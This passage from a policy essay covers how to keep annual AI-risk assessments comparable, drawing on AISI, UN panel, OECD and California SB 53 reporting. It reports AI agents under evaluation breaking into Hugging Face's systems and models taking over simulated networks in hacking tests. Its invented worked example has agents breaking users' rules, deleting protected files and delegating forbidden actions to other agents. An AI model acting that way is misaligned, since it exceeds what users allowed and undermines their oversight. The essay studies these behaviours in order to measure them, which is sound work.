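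The main objection is that governments cannot use a control group when the risks are severe. Bommasani and colleagues note that fields with stronger scientific foundations than AI, such as medicine, often prioritise randomised trials, but also warn that some harms from powerful AI could be irreversible. A government that believes a security rule could prevent the theft of a dangerous model can hardly exempt half of the developers to test the rule. A theft from an exempt company could also harm people outside the control group, including other developers' customers.

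The government would also learn very little from a trial of that kind. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose three for the new rule. If the rule had no effect, the chosen three would still all do better than the other three one time in 20, so even that result would only just meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Catastrophes may not happen in either group, so the trial would probably show no difference in how often they occur.

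The case for lotteries therefore seems strong for common, limited harms and weak for rare, extreme ones. For harms between these extremes, a government could require basic protections from every developer and randomise only additional measures, such as which companies receive a surprise inspection in a given month.

A company can compare a model with and without protections internally, without exposing the public to the unprotected version. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison as Moonshot. The cost would depend on the measure. Moonshot made its cuts after the initial training, so it did not have to train a model from scratch twice, but testing a change to the initial training data of a large model could be extremely expensive. The developer would also have to guard the weights of the unprotected version carefully or delete them after the test, because that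 version is more dangerous.

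## Laws, institutions and a protocol for a comparable annual series

Separating a policy's effect from other causes takes several years of figures collected in the same way. Four bodies already publish assessments of AI risk or company practice more or less regularly.

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research for governments. Representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advise its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but only by giving technical feedback (*Second Key Update*, 2025). Bengio also co-chairs a 40-member UN scientific panel that must report every year. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself and published its first *Frontier AI Trends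 Report* in December 2025. The OECD collects companies' voluntary reports on their own risk management.

| Publication | Is the method published? | Are earlier figures restated? | Who can change the definitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Cites its sources, but has no fixed set of measures | Has no series of its own | The chair and writers |
| UN panel | Cites its sources, but has no chapter on methods | Only one edition so far | The panel |
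| AISI trends report | Partly | Partly, in a later article | AISI |
| OECD company reports | Yes, including the companies' answers | Apparently not | The OECD, which designed the framework for the G7 governments |

AISI has done the most to keep its own tests comparable. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it estimates the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, and accepts that this limit understates what models can do. Its larger tests allow up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thinks models would do better still with more.

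AISI's published estimate of how quickly task length doubles has still changed, from every eight months in November 2025 to every 4.7 months in February 2026. This raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to nearly sixfold. AISI calls the change an acceleration, and some of it probably is, but the two estimates also used different data. The first included models from early 2023 onward, while the second started in late 2024. The first also relied on experts' guesses of how long each task takes a person, whereas AISI now has measured times for over a third of the tasks. Recalculating the November figure with February's start date and task times would show how much of the change is real.

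Outsiders cannot do this because the trends report omits model names and the details of dangerous tasks. The report also plots each model at its original release date, although AISI tested later versions of some older models. If the next edition tests every model at release, that change in method alone will make progress look faster.

Comparing figures from different sources can also hide a change. AISI's earlier hacking tests had shown open models six to ten months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model trailed by four to seven months at hacking, so the gap had narrowed by two or three months. Comparing the July figure with the trends report's estimate of four to eight months, which came from other organisations' tests of general ability, would suggest almost no change.

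The OECD changed its questionnaire between its first two rounds. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counts 25 reports published in 2025 and 31 submitted between June and September 2026 under version 2.0. The new version is simpler, adds tick boxes to several questions and encourages smaller companies to take part. These changes make it easier to compare companies with each other but harder to compare years, because a company may tick a box for a practice it would not have thought to describe. Suppose 10 of the 25 companies described some practice in their own words in 2025, and 25 of the 31 tick the box for it in 2026. The share would rise from 40% to 81%, though companies' practices might not have changed.

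The OECD can still make the two rounds comparable by rescoring both under one set of rules, because the old reports are public and the new form keeps space for written answers. Its next analysis will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

The two scientific reviews mostly quote other people's figures, so any break in comparability in those figures carries over into the reviews. The UN panel's report says the length of certain software tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. If the 2027 edition quotes METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, progress will appear to have accelerated, although METR has changed its tasks in the meantime.

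### What laws require

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents every year from January 2027. The first summaries will be hard to compare, for reasons that are easy to miss in the text of the law:

- Each summary covers the incidents that the office has reviewed since the last one, whenever they happened. If companies report 20 incidents a year and the office reviews 10 in the first year and 30 in the second, the count triples.
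- The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.
- The original reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot recount them.
- The office may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead, and that rule does not have to send reports to California. If developers took this route, the state's count could collapse overnight.

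Developers already have to give the date of each incident. Printing the totals by that date would solve the first problem.

The law also contains two definitions of "critical safety incident". For company reports, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Under the whistleblower protections, damage to property is enough, and less powerful models are also covered. The Attorney General must summarise whistleblowers' reports every year, also from January 2027, so the two summaries may use the term differently.

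Company disclosures under the law will also vary. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for them. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. If they redact part of a document, they need to keep the full text for only five years, which limits how far back anyone could rescore it.

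New York and Illinois have also enacted laws with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). When New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025, she announced that a new state office would publish yearly reports. The same incident could appear in all three states' figures, so they should not be added together unless the states use a common identifier for each incident.

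The EU's AI Act requires periodic reviews of the law but not yearly risk figures. Under Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The EU's AI Office must develop a method for evaluating risk levels. If it does this soon and keeps the method fixed, the 2029 evaluation could include several years of comparable figures.

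US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), written by a supporter, explains that developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about their most advanced systems, including the weights, before deployment. The department would test for dangers such as loss of control and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The bill will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first.

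### Updating a definition without losing the series

Lawmakers have good reasons to change definitions. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the case and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Widening the law to cover such cases would make it more useful but would also raise the count of reported incidents.

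More changes seem likely. On 18 November 2026, six weeks before the first yearly summary is due, California announced further steps towards mandatory safety standards, according to a press release from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions affect the count of critical safety incidents, because developers have to report only incidents that involve frontier models. The definition of "critical safety incident" itself is not on the list. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, the views of interested parties, simplicity, and whether outsiders can check who is covered, but the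 law does not mention comparability with earlier years.

At present, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose there are 10 such models with 5 incidents between them, and the legislature raises the threshold to 10²⁷, which leaves 4 models with 3 of the incidents. The count falls by 40%, while incidents per covered model rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Coverage would also change if the threshold stayed the same, because more models cross it every year as computing gets cheaper.

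As with the US crash reports, the state could continue its series by counting only incidents that qualify under both versions, here those involving models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. But SB 53 requires the reporting form to ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. An added field for training computation would take developers a minute to fill in and would let the state recalculate old totals if the threshold later changes.

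Such details are easiest to settle now. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues that California's early design choices will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### A protocol in eight steps

The following steps would make a yearly assessment comparable without stopping it from changing:

1. Write down every definition, give it a version number and print that number beside each figure.
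2. Divide the assessment into a frozen core and a changing part for new risks. Publish the two separately, because an average of both would move whenever the changing part did.
3. When a definition, tool or data source changes, use the old and new versions together for at least one edition.
4. Store the tasks, the software and the full transcripts, which record everything a model read, wrote and did during a test. Include the failed runs.
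5. Keep some retired models in working order, and test at least one of them again in every edition.
6. Publish the analysis plan before testing. It should name the main outcome, the rule for choosing models, the test date and the smallest change the test can detect.
7. Adopt a revision policy that says which changes require recalculating earlier figures, and keep every old edition online.
8. Give the series an owner that is independent of both the developers and the government whose policies it will help to judge, with funds for at least ten years.

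The last step may be the hardest. AISI has the skills, but it is part of the UK government. The UN panel is more independent of any one government, but it reviews evidence instead of running tests. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, reports that all 40 members' terms end in February 2029. If all the members were replaced at once, definitions could easily drift.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that scientific bodies need freedom from political influence to be credible, but must also be attuned to politics if governments are to use their work. The protocol offers a possible compromise, in which governments help choose the risks in the changing part but have no say over the core.

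### One risk over three editions

Suppose an institute tracks how often AI agents break their users' rules, for example by deleting files they were told to leave alone. Every December it tests the agent with the most users. The core of the test is 400 secret tasks in which breaking a stated rule is the quickest way to finish. A language model, the grader, reads each transcript and marks whether the agent broke the rule.

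In 2028, the institute adds 100 tasks on delegation, in which an agent can ask another agent to do what it is not allowed to do itself. In 2029, it learns that the grader's developer will soon withdraw it, and chooses a new grader that is better at spotting subtle violations. All the figures are invented:

| Share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, old grader | 12% | 9% | 7% |
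| Core tasks, new grader | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Delegation tasks, new grader | 8% | 20% | 26% |

If the institute had switched graders in 2029 without also running the old one, it would have published 12%, 9% and 10%, and readers would have thought that progress had stopped. By using both graders that year, it could show that rule-breaking on the core tasks kept falling. It had also stored its transcripts, so the new grader could score the two earlier editions. The institute publishes 15%, 12% and 10% as its revised series and leaves the original figures online. The size of the improvement still depends on the grader, and is a third with the new one and about 40% with the old one.

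If two agents' results on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a core of 400 tasks can reliably detect a fall of about five percentage points from 15%. The institute had worked this out in its 2027 analysis plan, which named the change over two years as the main outcome. It therefore reported the three-point fall in 2028 as inconclusive and the five-point fall in 2029 as a real change.

The delegation tasks had not been devised in 2027. The institute produced the table's figure for that year in 2028 by running the archived 2027 agent on the new tasks. The 2027 agent may have broken the rule less often only because it was worse at delegating, but the comparison still shows that this danger grew.

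The institute also uses the archived agent to check that the test hasn't changed. In 2029, it runs the agent on the core again and gets 15%, as before. A result of 11% would have suggested that something in the test had changed, such as the software that simulates the user's computer, and that part of the apparent improvement came from that change.

### Keeping retired models

An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running it requires a server with specialised chips. But an archive of only open-weight models would leave out most of the leading AI models.

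For closed models, an institute could contract with the developer to keep a private copy running for a few weeks each year. Governments could also hold the weights. The proposed Risk Evaluation Act would give the US government copies of the most advanced deployed models, although it aims to assess new systems, not preserve old ones. A store of powerful models would be an attractive target for thieves, so leaving each copy on its developer's secure servers seems safer.

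If a developer refuses, the institute can still run the model on a large pool of spare tasks before the model becomes unavailable. Later editions can then draw new tasks from the pool and will already have the old model's results on them. This works only for kinds of task that the pool already includes.

The archive must identify the exact version of each model, since several versions can share a name. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version. This version took over one simulated company network in six of ten attempts, and a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. An institute that archived only the name could later mistake a difference between versions for a change in its test.

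### Does a fixed method miss new risks?

The main objection to a frozen core is that AI changes too quickly for one. The UN panel's report calls for evaluation frameworks that are "adaptive, dynamic, system-level, and context-relevant", and for tests of the whole deployed system, including its tools and users. A core designed in 2023 around questions and answers would have given no warning that agents might break into another company's systems.

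The worked example supports this objection. Rule-breaking on the core tasks fell by a third while rule-breaking through delegation more than tripled, so a minister who quoted only the core-task figure would have given a badly misleading picture.

The usual reply is that the changing part exists to catch new risks, and the example also supports that. Without the core, the institute could not have known whether the old kind of rule-breaking had become rarer or whether the institute had just stopped measuring it. Archived models make the reply much stronger, because running a new test on them can provide a baseline from before anyone had thought of the risk.

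Urgent findings can be published between annual editions without changing the core that is repeated each year. The UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, months before its next annual report. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

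Cost is a stronger objection to the core. An institute with a small budget might spend nearly all of it repeating old tests, especially if its funders want an unbroken series of results. Limiting the core to half of the testing budget would reduce this risk. The objection therefore seems to apply to assessments that consist only of a frozen core, and to be a much weaker argument against having any core.

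### What the core costs and when to retire it

Repeating the tests would be fairly cheap. With 400 tasks, ten attempts at each and AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, testing one model would use at most 10 billion tokens, or $20,000 at a hypothetical price of $2 per million. A limit of 100 million tokens would raise that maximum to $800,000, so a low fixed limit saves money as well as keeping results comparable. Salaries, secure storage and access to old models would probably cost more than the tests, and an overlap year would add to the total.

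The core also has a scientific drawback, because its conditions become less realistic every year. Agents in 2029 may work for days with tools that did not exist in 2027, so the institute would need a second run under the best conditions available at the time.

The institute should decide in advance when it will retire the core, since it will be tempted to keep a test with flattering results and drop one with embarrassing results. The clearest reason to retire the core is saturation. In the example, once agents break rules on fewer than about eight of the 400 tasks (2%), even a fall to zero would be hard to tell from chance. The institute should also retire the core if people stop using AI for anything like its tasks, or if the tasks leak, which it can detect by comparing results on the core with results on fresh tasks of the same kind.

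Work on a successor has to start well before that point. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. AISI is now developing harder tests.

In the example, the institute could start building a new core when the rate reaches 5% and run both cores for two editions. It could then publish the old tasks so that outsiders can check the results based on them.
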